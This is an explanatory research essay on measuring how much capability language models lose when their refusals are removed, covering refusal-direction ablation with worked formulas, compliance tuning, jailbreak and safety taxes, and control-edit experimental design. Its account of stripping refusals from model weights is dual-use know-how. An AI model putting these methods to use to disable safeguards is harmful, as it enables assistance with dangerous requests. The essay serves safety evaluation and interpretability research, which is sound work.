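# Measuring the capability cost of removing refusals, apart from ordinary fine-tuning damage

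## How refusals are removed and why scores change afterwards

Refusal removal alters a language model so that it stops declining requests that its developer trained it to decline. Anyone who has the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine what it writes, can attempt it. That includes developers of closed models and anyone who downloads the published weights of an open-weight model. Afterwards, the model's scores on standard tests of knowledge, mathematics or coding often change, typically by a few percentage points or less.

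Scores can change after refusals are removed for reasons other than the loss of the refusals. Almost any alteration of a trained model shifts its scores a little, and so can the choice of training data, the random seed, or the program that grades the answers. Separating these effects from the effect of removing refusals is a measurement problem, and it starts with how models learn to refuse.

### Where refusals come from

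A model that has only been pretrained (trained to predict the next word over a very large body of text) will answer many harmful requests. It learns to refuse mostly in later training. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer collects prompts with the answers it wants and adjusts the weights to make those answers more probable. If some of the prompts are harmful and are paired with polite refusals, the model learns to refuse. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), drawing on earlier work, reports that if about 5% of the training pairs are of this kind, that is often enough for the model to answer about 95% of toxic prompts safely.

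A reinforcement stage usually follows. The model writes answers, a separate scoring model grades them, and training adjusts the weights to make highly graded answers more likely. Some developers skip the scoring model and train directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. *RISA* (2026) describes this method, which is called Direct Preference Optimization.

OpenAI has changed which answers it rewards in training. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) explains that the company trained o3 either to comply fully or to refuse outright. For GPT-5, OpenAI multiplied a safety grade by a helpfulness grade, each between 0 and 1, so a clearly unsafe answer gets no reward but a safe partial answer can get a substantial one. A model trained this way has no clear boundary between answering and refusing, which makes it harder to establish that its refusals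 have been removed.

The safety training method also affects what there is to remove. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) applied three kinds of safety training to three pretrained models. With Llama-3.1-8B, harmful requests from one test set succeeded 65.5% of the time before safety training, 34.3% after plain supervised training, 6.7% after supervised training with written-out safety reasoning, and 1.2% after preference training. Refusals of harmless prompts that sound harmful rose from 6.0% to 59.6%, 42.8% and 34.4% respectively. The internal pattern associated with refusing also differed between methods. A removal cost measured on one model may therefore not apply to another, even one of the same size and architecture.

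### Why people remove them

One reason to remove refusals is safety testing. Before OpenAI released its open-weight model gpt-oss, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, tried to find out how dangerous malicious actors could make it. The released model scored 0.0 on a biology test with long written answers because it refused, so the score doesn't show what the model knows. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) includes a rule that assessors should judge an open-weight model by what a well-resourced actor could extract from it through fine-tuning.

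Developers of closed models do something similar. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 (2026) describes tests on several "helpful-only" snapshots, which are versions trained or altered to comply with all requests. If removing refusals also makes a model less capable, these tests will understate the danger, which is the main practical reason to care how much capability is lost.

Researchers also remove refusals to learn how refusing works inside a model. Other people can download models with refusals already removed. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (10a Labs, 2026) found 3,471 original "uncensored" models on the sharing site Hugging Face between January 2024 and March 2026, plus 8,164 compressed copies. New originals rose from about 89 a month to about 338 after a tool automated the removal of refusals in late 2025. Of 1,643 applications built on such models, 37% were general chatbots,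 and 10a Labs classed 25% as explicitly malicious. Counts vary with the method. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025), a study of cybercrime, had already put the number of uncensored models on the site at 11,598.

### Refusal ablation

There are two main ways to remove refusals. Refusal ablation, which hobbyists call abliteration, edits the model without further training on answers. As a model processes text, it keeps a list of numbers for each word or word-piece, and each layer reads that list and adds to its values. These running lists are called the residual stream. The list at any one stage is an activation, written h, which can be pictured as a point in a space with several thousand dimensions.

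Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, recorded activations while 13 open chat models read harmful and harmless instructions. They averaged each set and subtracted the harmless mean from the harmful one. This difference-in-means, scaled to length 1, is the refusal direction r. Each layer and position gives its own candidate, and they kept the one that best controlled refusal while otherwise changing the model's behaviour least. (So the published direction has already passed a screen for side effects.) To ablate it, they removed from every activation the part that lies along r:

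h′ = h − (r·h)r

Here r·h, the dot product, measures how far h extends in the direction r.

Take a toy model with only two dimensions. Suppose the harmful mean is (4, 5) and the harmless mean is (1, 1). The difference is (3, 4), which has length 5, so r = (0.6, 0.8). For the harmful mean, r·h = 0.6×4 + 0.8×5 = 6.4, and

h′ = (4, 5) − 6.4 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.16, −0.12).

For the harmless mean, r·h = 1.4, and

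h′ = (1, 1) − 1.4 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.16, −0.12).

Both means end up at the same point, so later layers can no longer use this direction to tell harmful prompts from harmless ones. The harmless mean also moved, by 1.4 units, because the projection applies to every prompt, including algebra questions. If the model used that direction for anything besides refusing, other abilities can suffer.

Arditi and colleagues also made the change permanent by removing the component along r from every weight matrix that writes into the residual stream. They showed that this is mathematically equivalent to projecting r out of the activations while the model runs. Most of their benchmark scores barely changed, but scores on TruthfulQA, which tests resistance to popular falsehoods, consistently changed more.

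Arditi and colleagues allow that the direction r might stand for something like "harm" or "danger", rather than only refusal. *Minionese* (2026) reviews later work that found separate directions for recognising harm and for refusing, and families of directions that can control refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) computed a direction for each of 11 kinds of prompt that call for a refusal or some other form of non-compliance. Typical pairs had a cosine similarity of 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means identical and 0 means perpendicular. Ablating the safety direction nearly eliminated safety refusals, yet the model still declined roughly 30–50% of requests that were incomplete, unanswerable or beyond its abilities. An ablation can therefore leave some refusals in place while also erasing something that other tasks use.

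### Compliance tuning

Compliance tuning, also called anti-refusal training, uses the methods of safety training to make a model comply instead of refuse. The supervised version pairs requests that the model would refuse with answers that comply, and adjusts the weights to make those answers more probable. In the reinforcement learning version, the model writes its own answers and training rewards the compliant ones.

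Wallace and colleagues used reinforcement learning to remove refusals from gpt-oss. They report refusal rates near 0% on unsafe prompts, and say that scores on benchmarks such as GPQA, a hard science test, held up after "mild hyperparameter tuning". Hyperparameters are the settings of a training run, such as how large a step each update takes. If researchers adjust them until the scores hold, the small loss is partly due to the tuning, and a careless run on the same data might have lowered scores more.

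Compliance tuning also gives the model example answers to imitate, which ablation does not. The model can pick up the length, tone and subject matter of those answers along with the willingness to comply. Helpful-only training can have side effects on character as well as ability.

### The tests

Eight benchmarks do most of the work in this area.

- MMLU asks multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from elementary to professional level, as *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (2020) sets out.
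- MMLU-Pro is a harder successor with ten answer options where MMLU has four, and more questions that need reasoning. *MMLU-Pro* (2024) found that rewording the prompt shifts scores by about 2%, against 4–5% on MMLU.
- GSM8K, from Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, consists of about 8,500 grade-school word problems that take several steps.
- TruthfulQA has 817 questions that tempt a model to repeat common falsehoods; *TruthfulQA* (2021) spreads them over 38 categories. Some, such as conspiracies and stereotypes, lie close to what models refuse to discuss.
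- GPQA contains 448 expert-written questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Experts get 65% and skilled outsiders with web access 34%, according to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026). Its "Diamond" subset has 198 questions.
- WMDP tests knowledge that could help someone build weapons or attack computers, in multiple-choice form. *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024) gives 4,157 questions, though the set in later use has 3,668.
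- IFEval checks whether a model follows instructions that a program can verify, such as a minimum word count.
- HumanEval asks for short Python functions and runs them against unit tests.

WMDP covers hazardous subjects, but its multiple-choice format makes it hard to see the effect of removing refusals. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues, 2026) tested two models on the same questions with and without answer options. The models refused a substantial share of the questions without options but almost always picked a letter when given options. Removing the refusal direction left the letter probabilities essentially unchanged. A steady WMDP score after ablation is therefore decent evidence that the hazardous knowledge survived, but it can't show whether the model will now write that knowledge out when asked.

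### Why a score moves

Suppose an altered model scores three points lower than the original, the released model before any alteration. At least seven explanations are available.

- The model has lost refusal machinery that also served some other purpose, which would be a true cost of the removal.
- Any edit or training run of similar size would have disturbed the model about as much, whatever its target.
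- The new training data pulled the model towards a different subject matter or style, for instance shorter answers with less working.
- The training settings were too aggressive, and would have done damage with any data.
- Sampling noise produced the gap: on GPQA Diamond, two questions are worth a whole percentage point.
- The marking program missed correct answers because the altered model phrases them differently.
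- Contamination distorted the comparison, because one model's training data contained the test questions.

The scoring fault is plausible because marking is fragile. The *LFM2 Technical Report* (2025) describes a program for marking MMLU-Pro that tries five patterns in order ("answer is (X)", "choice X" and so on), then falls back on any letter followed by a delimiter. A model that changes how it states its final answer can lose marks even if its knowledge is intact. Contamination can also distort scores. When Wallace and colleagues went beyond removing refusals and trained gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology, their data included GPQA's biology questions and WMDP's biology and chemistry sets. That was reasonable for their purpose, but it makes those questions unsuitable for testing the resulting model.

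Several of these causes can act at once. Contamination and answering questions that the original model refused both raise scores, so a total change of zero can hide a real loss. All seven causes can apply to compliance tuning, but ablation involves no training on answers, which mostly rules out data style, training settings and contamination.

### Three costs with similar names

The literature has several "taxes" in this neighbourhood, and they are easy to mix up.

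The alignment tax is the ability that a model loses when its developer adds safety. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) traces the study of it to work from 2021. *Safety Tax* (2025) introduced the term "safety tax" for the same kind of loss in reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer. In that paper, training on plain refusals cut reasoning accuracy by about 15 points in two models. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) treats the two terms as one idea. *SAVeR²* (2026) defines the safety tax as the whole drop from before safety training to after it, and attributes all of that drop to the safety training. However, a training run of the same length on unrelated data might have lowered the score too, and the same problem arises when a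 drop after refusal removal is attributed entirely to the removal.

The jailbreak tax is the ability lost when a user gets round the refusals, normally with a specially written prompt. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, made models refuse harmless questions with known answers, such as school mathematics, then jailbroke them and marked the results. Their measure is

(baseline accuracy − jailbroken accuracy) ÷ baseline accuracy,

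where the jailbroken accuracy counts only questions that the model answered. A fall from 80% to 60% is therefore a tax of 25%, not 20. The worst attacks cost up to 92% of accuracy on mathematics and the best cost almost nothing, from which Nikolić and colleagues infer that the alignment tax in their models was small at most. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) tried 28 jailbreaks on five Claude models and found that the tax shrinks as models become more capable, though some loss persists on tasks heavy in reasoning.

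The capability loss from removing refusals from the weights differs from both. It is measured against the safety-trained model rather than the model before safety training, and on ordinary prompts without a jailbreak. Deleting one direction does not undo everything else that safety training did to the weights, so there is no reason to expect it to restore the capability lost to the alignment tax.

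The distinction between jailbreaking a model and changing its weights is not always clear. One of the eight attacks that Nikolić and colleagues tested is fine-tuning. They retrained the model on ordinary questions and answers in the subject it had learned to refuse. They report the result as a jailbreak tax, but in this case they measured the capability lost by changing the weights.

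## Defining the cost and choosing the models to compare

The simplest measure of the capability cost of removing refusals is the total change, which is the altered model's score minus the original model's. Anyone deciding whether to use the altered model needs this number, but they can't tell from it why the score changed. Many published "costs" and "taxes" are differences of this kind.

### What a before-and-after difference can show

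*SAVeR²* gives a formula for the safety tax introduced earlier. Let J(θ) be the average score of a model with weights θ on harmless reasoning problems. Let θ₀ be the weights before safety training and θ the weights after it. The safety tax is then

T = max(J(θ₀) − J(θ), 0).

A model whose score falls from 70 to 65 has a tax of 5, and one whose score rises from 70 to 72 has a tax of 0. This is an ordinary use of the term. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) defines the alignment tax as the same kind of difference, but without the floor at zero.

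This is accurate as a description. If the test conditions were identical and the gap is larger than noise, the training procedure as a whole, including its data, settings and length, caused the drop. But J(θ₀) and J(θ) are not enough to support *SAVeR²*'s interpretation that the procedure's safety content caused it, because neither measures how the model would perform after the same procedure with unrelated data.

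The floor at zero also biases averages upward, though this is a smaller problem. Suppose training has no effect, but noise moves each result up or down by one point with equal probability. The plain differences average zero, but the floored taxes are 0 and 1, which average half a point. Anyone who averages floored taxes over many models or benchmarks will therefore find a capability loss that training did not cause.

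A tax of zero is also hard to interpret. The SAVeR² method trains on mathematics, coding and general reasoning problems alongside the safety data. With a 14-billion-parameter model, the average over five general benchmarks rose from 73.35 to 73.84, so the formula gives no tax. But the reasoning data may have made up for a loss. One of the paper's experiments suggests this. When the 7-billion-parameter version was trained without the reasoning data, it scored 90.60 instead of 93.06 on the mathematics test MATH-500, and 30.13 instead of 33.73 on a coding test.

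In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025), four reasoning models generally did worse on mathematics, science and general reasoning tests after refusal ablation. The paper suggests this is due to "partial entanglement" between the refusal direction and general ability. That may be right, but an equally large edit along an unrelated direction might have lowered the scores just as much.

Subtracting the original model's score keeps a strong model from looking undamaged merely because it started high. *Comparative Analysis of LLM Abliteration Methods* (2025) reports each result as a change from the original, "to isolate abliteration effects from inherent model differences". But the subtraction can't separate the effect of ablating refusal from the effect of making any edit to the weights.

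Experiments on safety training suggest that these other effects can be large. *Safety Tax* trained the same 32-billion-parameter reasoning model separately on two safety datasets, with the same settings and five passes over 1,000 examples each time. The model's average reasoning score fell by 7.09 points after training on examples with long reasoning, and by 30.91 points after training on short, direct refusals. The direct refusals also made the model much safer, so part of the larger drop might be due to the added safety.

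*Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* comes closer to holding safety constant. The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model on the direct-refusal dataset, and its average reasoning score fell from 57.8 to 18.5. They then had the original model restate the dataset's reasoning and answers in its own words and repeated the training with the same settings, and the score fell only to 48.7. The safety scores were similar, at 99.5% and 96.3%. Rewording the data therefore removed about 30 points of the 39.3-point "safety tax".

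The capability cost also depends on how training changes the weights. Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, compared ordinary fine-tuning, which updates every weight, with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to some of them. Both methods used direct refusals and reached comparable safety, but full fine-tuning lowered reasoning scores, while LoRA kept them close to where they started. This advantage did not carry over to a model trained for instruction following instead of reasoning. A before-and-after comparison would attribute the reasoning models' losses entirely to safety, even though LoRA avoided most of the loss while still teaching the models to refuse.

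### Adding a control model

A third model can supply the missing comparison. The experimenter starts again from the original and alters it in a comparable way, but aims the alteration at something other than refusal. For refusal ablation this is a control edit, and for compliance tuning it is a control run. All three models then answer the same questions. If O is the original's score, A the altered model's and C the control's:

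total change = A − O

generic change = C − O

removal-specific change = (A − O) − (C − O) = A − C

In an invented example, the original model scores 80, the compliance-tuned model scores 74, and a control copy of the original tuned on unrelated data scores 76. The total change is 74 − 80 = −6 points. The generic change is 76 − 80 = −4, and the removal-specific change is 74 − 76 = −2. Someone who tested only the original and compliance-tuned models would report a drop three times as large as the removal-specific one.

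The control's score decides how the six points divide. Keeping the original at 80 and the compliance-tuned model at 74:

| Control's score | Generic change | Removal-specific change |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 0 | −6 |
| 76 | −4 | −2 |
| 73 | −7 | +1 |

In the bottom row, training on unrelated data did more damage than training the model to comply, so the removal-specific change is positive even though the altered model is six points worse than the original.

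O cancels in the last line of the algebra, so the estimate of the removal-specific change is the altered model's score minus the control's. The original's score is needed only to calculate the generic and total changes. This is useful because the original's score is sometimes the least reliable of the three. Suppose the original refuses a few test questions and so scores 78 instead of 80. The total change becomes −4 and the generic change −2, but the removal-specific change is still −2, provided the control doesn't refuse those questions too.

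The cancellation works only if both subtractions use the same O. If a researcher takes the total change from one publication and the generic change from another, the two originals may have been tested with different prompts or grading, and the difference between their scores ends up in the estimate. The altered model and the control must also come from the same original weights. A pretrained model that never had safety training cannot serve as the control, because it also lacks everything else O learned after pretraining.

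*Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?* (2026) reports scores for all three versions of Qwen3-32B on 1,000 MMLU questions. The original model scored 74.7%, the model with the refusal direction ablated scored 72.6%, and the model with a random direction ablated scored 74.8%. The total change is therefore −2.1 points, made up of a generic change of +0.1 and a removal-specific change of −2.2. These scores suggest that the whole loss came from ablating the refusal direction, but the 22-question gap between the two ablated models still has to be tested for significance.

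Yoon, Park and Ritter (2026), in *Who Pays More for Safety?*, used a similar design to study the effect of adding safety training, rather than removing refusals, in different languages. They trained two models from Qwen3-8B-Base on 80,000 examples each. Both models saw the same 60,000 examples, and the other 20,000 were ordinary instructions for one model and safety examples for the other. A judge model then compared their answers to harmless prompts that sound sensitive. It preferred the answer from the model without safety data 57.9% of the time in English, against an average of 41.6% in four other languages. Because the study compared the two trained models directly, it did not need a score for the untrained starting model.

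Yoon and colleagues' main experiment used released models, whose safety data is not public, so they couldn't train a matching pair. Instead they ablated refusal and treated the result as the model without safety training. Any damage from the ablation makes this reference model worse, so safety training seems to reduce capability less than it does. They recognised this problem, but argued that it matters only if the damage is uneven across languages, because they were asking whether safety training reduces capability more in some languages than in English. On a harmless multilingual test, the gap between the released and ablated models differed from the English gap by an average of 0.56 points for the least affected model family and 1.93 for the most affected. The argument is reasonable for comparing languages, but it wouldn't work for measuring the capability lost to ablation itself.

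### What the subtraction assumes

The arithmetic is trivial, and the difficulty lies in whether the control deserves its name. The estimate depends on three assumptions.

**The control matches the treatment in everything except its target.** Any other difference between them is counted in the removal-specific change. In the invented example, suppose the control run had been half as long and had lowered the score by 2 points instead of 4. The control would score 78, and the removal-specific change would double to −4 even though the compliance-tuned model had not changed. The wording experiment above shows how large this error could be. If the compliance answers came from another model and the control answers came from the original model, a large loss due to unfamiliar wording would look like a cost of removing refusals.

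Even carefully matched models can differ in more than safety content. In the pair that Yoon and colleagues trained, the 20,000 safety examples were all in English, while the 20,000 ordinary instructions covered six languages, so the models also differed in language mix. This mismatch probably biased the comparison against their result. The measured cost was highest in English, whereas less training in other languages should have made the safety-trained model look worse in those languages. In another study, a similar mismatch could easily bias the comparison toward the result.

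**The control must not weaken refusal.** If it does, its score includes part of the cost of removing refusals, and subtracting that score understates the cost. *Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP* (2026) reports that ablating random directions left refusal unchanged in Qwen3 8B and 14B but raised the share of harmful requests that succeeded from 0.22 to 0.45 in the 1.7B model. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) found that fine-tuning on harmless data can be enough to disrupt refusals. Researchers therefore have to measure refusal in both the control and the altered model.

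**The effects add up.** The generic and removal-specific changes always sum to the total, because C cancels between them. Additivity matters for what the removal-specific number means. There are four possible states of the model in the invented example, and an experimenter can observe only three:

| | Refusals intact | Refusals removed |
|---|---|---|
| Weights otherwise undisturbed | 80 (original) | cannot be observed |
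| Weights disturbed | 76 (control) | 74 (compliance-tuned) |

The top right cell is empty because nobody can remove refusals from a model without disturbing its weights. The estimate of −2 comes from the bottom row, so it measures the effect of removing refusals from a model that is already somewhat damaged. If the two effects are additive, the difference in the top row would also be −2 and the missing score would be 78, but otherwise the missing score can't be worked out from the other three.

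They can fail to add up for several reasons:

- A score can hit a floor. Guessing earns about 25% on a test with four options, so if the control is already down to 27%, the altered model has little room to fall further. The removal-specific change will look tiny even if removing refusals from an undamaged model would cost ten points.
- Both kinds of damage can hit the same questions, and a model can lose a question only once. Suppose that disturbance alone would halve a score of 80 to 40, and that removal alone would do the same. If the two strike questions independently, together they leave 20. The estimate is then 20 − 40 = −20, half of what removal alone would have cost.
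- A model may have two ways of solving a problem. Disturbing the weights might break one and removing refusals might break the other. Each change would be harmless alone, but together they lose the answer, and the subtraction assigns the entire loss to the removal.

Overlap between damaged questions matters much less when the changes are small. If disturbance lowers a score from 80 to 76 and removal alone would lower it from 80 to 78, independent losses give a combined score of 74.1, so the estimated effect of removal is −1.9 points instead of −2. Most benchmark changes after refusal removal are about this size, so overlap is rarely the main concern, though backup routes could still matter.

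SAVeR² contains a piece of mathematics that bears on this. Besides its before-and-after definition, the paper has a formula for the tax of a single training step. It compares the reasoning score after a step on reasoning data alone with the score after a step on reasoning and safety data together, so the reasoning-only step acts as a control. The tax of one step is

−η⟨g_s, g_r⟩ + O(η²),

where η is the size of the step and g_s and g_r are the gradients for safety and reasoning, which determine the direction each kind of data pushes the weights. The inner product ⟨g_s, g_r⟩ is negative when the two pushes partly oppose each other, and then the step has a cost. The size of the reasoning push doesn't appear in the leading term, because it cancels just as O does. Interactions between the pushes are confined to the remainder, which shrinks with the square of the step size. For one small step,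 then, the effects very nearly add up. A full training run takes many steps, and the remainders can accumulate.

An experimenter can test additivity indirectly by running the removal at two intensities, such as a short and a long compliance run that both eliminate refusals, each with its own matching control. If A − C is about −2 both times even though the generic change has doubled, the amount of disturbance makes little difference, and the estimate probably measures the cost of removing refusals. If A − C goes from −2 to −5, a single figure for that cost would be misleading, and it is more accurate to report both.

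### Which removal to measure

"The cost of removing refusals" can also mean the cost of the best removal anyone has achieved, of a typical removal, or of the removal used to make a particular model that many people download. These costs can differ by several points for the same original model.

For a developer testing how dangerous its model could become, the relevant capability loss is from the best available method of removing refusals, because a capable attacker would use it. That method is also the right one for testing whether refusing and reasoning can be separated inside the model. If one method removes refusals without reducing capability, the losses from other methods come from the methods themselves and not from removing refusals. Estimating a typical loss requires averaging over a sample of methods and of people applying them. The loss in a popular downloadable model matters to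 its users, who get whatever damage its maker did.

A June 2026 measurement of an ablated version of Qwen3.5-27B is an example of the last kind. The ablated model has about 216,000 downloads, and its publisher calls the edit a "crude, proof-of-concept implementation". Its MMLU score fell 0.66 points, from 84.44% to 83.78%. Its score on MC2, a version of TruthfulQA that measures how much probability the model assigns to the true answers, fell 6.87 points, from 58.25% to 51.39% (the published scores are rounded). These are total changes for one file, and they don't show how much loss is unavoidable with ablation, because the edit used a direction picked by rule of thumb, without the screening for side effects that Arditi and colleagues applied.

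Separating the loss caused by a crude edit from the loss caused by ablation itself requires a careful edit of the same model. The person who ran the test made one, after predicting that crudeness explained about three-quarters of the popular edit's loss. In a fresh run of all three models, the original scored 58.36% on MC2, the popular edit 51.34% and the careful edit 52.20%. The losses were 7.02 and 6.16 points, so careful selection recovered only 0.86 points, and crudeness explained about an eighth of the popular edit's loss. The careful edit also removed refusals more completely, which slightly biases the comparison against it.

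The original model's score moved from 58.25% to 58.36% between the two tests because the second used different software to run the model. That shift is harmless here, but it shows why all the models should be run with the same software in the same session. They should also have the same numerical precision. Many downloads are compressed copies, and comparing one with an uncompressed original adds the damage from compression to the measured capability loss from removing refusals.

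The remaining 6.16 points can't yet be attributed entirely to removing refusals from Qwen3.5-27B, because the careful edit is a second altered model and the comparison still has no control. Any edit of that size to the same weight matrices might produce some of those points, and measuring how many requires an edit that targets something other than refusal.

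## Control edits for refusal ablation

The natural control for refusal ablation repeats the edit with a direction unrelated to refusal. The choice of direction can determine the result. Refusal ablation will appear to harm capabilities more if the model hardly uses the control direction, and less if that direction overlaps with refusal.

### Random directions

The weakest control removes a random direction. The experimenter draws a random number for each dimension of the residual stream, scales the resulting vector to length 1, and projects it out of the same weight matrices that refusal ablation edits. If this model loses as much capability as the refusal-ablated one, the loss probably comes from the editing process, such as rounding the rewritten weights, and not from removing the refusal direction.

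*Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?* made this comparison in six models, each tested on 1,000 MMLU questions. The last column is the refusal-ablation score minus the random-ablation score.

| Model | Original | Refusal ablated | Random ablated | Removal-specific change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 65.7 | 66.2 | 65.9 | +0.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 69.4 | 70.1 | 69.7 | +0.4 |
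| Qwen3-14B | 64.8 | 65.2 | 64.2 | +1.0 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 71.2 | 71.3 | 71.4 | −0.1 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 76.4 | 76.2 | 76.9 | −0.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 74.7 | 72.6 | 74.8 | −2.2 |

The paper concludes that both kinds of ablation leave general capability intact. With 1,000 questions, that conclusion is safe only for large losses.

The two ablated versions of Qwen3-32B are 22 questions apart. Whether that could be chance depends on how many questions exactly one of the two models got right. Chance would rarely produce the gap if there were 60 such questions, split 41 to 19, but easily could if there were 200, split 111 to 89. The gap is significant at the usual 5% level if there were fewer than about 126 such questions, or fewer than about 70 after allowing for Qwen3-32B being the most extreme of six models. The published table gives only total scores, so it can't show whether the gap is significant.

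In the other five models, the gaps run from −0.7 to +1.0 points. If two models disagree on 100 questions out of 1,000, the margin of error on their difference is about two points either way, so these rows are good evidence against a five-point loss but not against a one-point loss. The models also had to answer within four tokens (word-pieces), too few for written working, which limits what these rows can detect.

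The Gemma-3-12B and Qwen3-14B rows need extra caution. The researchers found no clean refusal direction for Gemma-3-12B, and ablating the one they used raised the success rate of harmful requests by only 10.6 points, so the steady MMLU score is weak evidence about how much capability is lost when refusals are removed. Qwen3-14B scores 64.8 here, below the smaller Qwen3 model, but 75.6 in another table in the same paper, on 500 MMLU questions marked the same way. Sampling noise can't plausibly explain a gap of nearly 11 points, so the two tests must have differed in some other way.

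The table also has only one random-ablation score per model, which can't show how much the damage varies between random directions. To show at the 5% level that ablating the refusal direction does more damage than ablating random ones, an experimenter needs to test at least 19 random directions and find that all of them do less damage. If the refusal direction were no different from the random ones, it would still do the most damage of the 20 by chance one time in 20.

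For its main measurement, the study did ablate ten random directions as controls. The researchers forced each model to begin a harmful answer and then asked it whether it had meant to say that. They measured how much more often the model said yes about its own answers than about the forced ones. In Qwen3-14B, this gap fell from 41.8 points to 0.5 after refusal ablation. The ten random ablations also closed the gap, to between −4.4 and −1.8, so the fall is not strong evidence that the refusal direction matters. Ten unrelated directions would be unlikely to give such similar results, so the cause may be something all the edits had in common, such as how the researchers saved or ran the edited weights. An easy way to check is to put the original model through the same editing steps without removing anything, and test that copy as well.

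### When a random direction is too easy

In a space with thousands of dimensions, two random directions are nearly always almost perpendicular. Their cosine similarity averages zero and typically differs from zero by about 1/√d, where d is the number of dimensions. For Qwen3-14B, which has 5,120 dimensions, that is 0.014. In *SteerCheck*, Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026) compared 320 random directions in this model with a direction they had computed for a particular behaviour, and also measured a spread of 0.014. Ablating a random direction therefore barely affects any other direction chosen in advance, including the ones the model relies on.

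Ablating the refusal direction is unlikely to be so harmless. A model's activations vary much more along some directions than others, and a difference between two averages can easily lie along the high-variance ones. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026) compared questions that Qwen3-1.7B declined for lack of knowledge with questions it got wrong. The difference between the two mean activations lay almost entirely in the plane of the two directions along which activations varied most. If safety refusals behave similarly, ablating the refusal direction removes a lot of the variation in activations, whatever that variation represents, and ablating a random direction is not a comparable control.

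Using a random direction of equal size goes part of the way towards fixing this. "Size" needs care here. In activation steering, where researchers add a vector to the activations instead of projecting one out, they can simply make the random vector as long as the real one. In ablation every direction already has length 1, so the thing to match is the change in the weights. Ablation replaces a weight matrix W with

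W′ = W − r(rᵀW),

and the size of the change is the length of rᵀW. Suppose W is a two-by-two matrix with 3 and 1 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Ablating (1, 0) changes it by 3 and ablating (0, 1) changes it by 1, although both directions have length 1. To match a large refusal edit, the experimenter can remove several random directions until the total change is as big. That rules out the sheer amount of weight change as the explanation for a loss. It doesn't ensure that the model was using what the control removed.

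Luo and colleagues used a stricter control when steering Qwen3-14B away from sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with the user. They drew random directions only from the eight dimensions along which activations varied most. The top 5% of these directions had effects above 3.84 on their scale, compared with 2.35 for ordinary random directions. The real direction had an effect of 4.23. A control drawn from directions the model uses was therefore much harder to beat, and the same seems likely to hold for damage to benchmark scores.

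It also helps to confirm that a control edit had some effect. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) reports that ablating a random direction changed the wording of 42 out of 50 answers, while the behaviour under study appeared in 19 answers with the edit and 21 without it. The edit therefore had some effect, but even a small effect can change the wording, because a model writes one token at a time and flipping a single near-tie between tokens can change everything that follows.

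The opposite problem is a random control that removes refusals, as happened with Qwen3-1.7B in *Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP*. Ablating the ordinary difference-in-means direction raised the success rate of harmful requests from 0.22 to 0.80, and the random edits produced an increase about 40% as large. The model's refusals may have been fragile, since it already complied with about a fifth of the requests. Its small size alone probably doesn't explain the result, because one direction in 2,048 is still a tiny share.

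The same study found that Qwen3-14B's MMLU score dropped after refusal ablation, and its author could not explain why. Random ablation had not changed the model's refusals, so it is a good candidate for a control. If random ablation also lowered the MMLU score, the model would be sensitive to editing in general.

### Shuffled labels and unrelated concepts

To compute a shuffled-label direction, the experimenter uses the same prompts and calculation as for the refusal direction, but first shuffles the "harmful" and "harmless" labels. Shuffling is meant to remove the distinction between harmful and harmless prompts from the direction without changing the rest of the method, but much of that distinction can remain.

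The toy model from earlier shows why. Suppose that every harmful prompt differs from its harmless partner by exactly (3, 4). Swapping the labels on some pairs turns their differences into (−3, −4). The average of any unequal mixture is a shorter vector along the same line, and scaling it to length 1 gives the refusal direction r or its opposite, −r. Real pairs differ in more varied ways, so shuffling recovers the direction only partially, but Luo and colleagues found that 25.3% of their shuffled directions had a cosine similarity above 0.5 with the real one. For another set of prompts, about complying with harmless requests, the figure was 32% to 46% depending on the layer. Adding more prompt pairs doesn't automatically help, because the real signal in the shuffled average shrinks at the same rate as the noise.

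This is a bigger problem for ablation than for steering, because projecting out −r is the same edit as projecting out r, whereas steering along −r has roughly the opposite effect to steering along r. If a shuffled direction has cosine similarity c with r, ablating it removes a fraction c² of an activation that lies along r. The cosines in the sycophancy experiment were centred near zero with a standard deviation of 0.577, so the average c² was about 0.33. With similar prompts, a shuffled control edit would on average remove about a third of the component along r, which it is supposed to leave intact. The experimenter can avoid this by first subtracting from each shuffled direction its component along r.

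Ablating a direction for an unrelated concept tests whether removing any meaningful feature does as much damage. Frank (2026), in *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned*, studied models that refuse politically sensitive questions about China, and ablated sentiment, formality and random directions at six layers in each of five models. The largest change in refusal from any of these controls was 8.3 percentage points, or four prompts out of 48, whereas Frank reports that ablating the political direction eliminated refusal. But that contrast depended on a well-chosen political direction. One computed from a broader set of prompts lowered refusal in Qwen3-8B only from 23.6% to about 18.4%, while the strongest control in that model changed it by 2.8 points.

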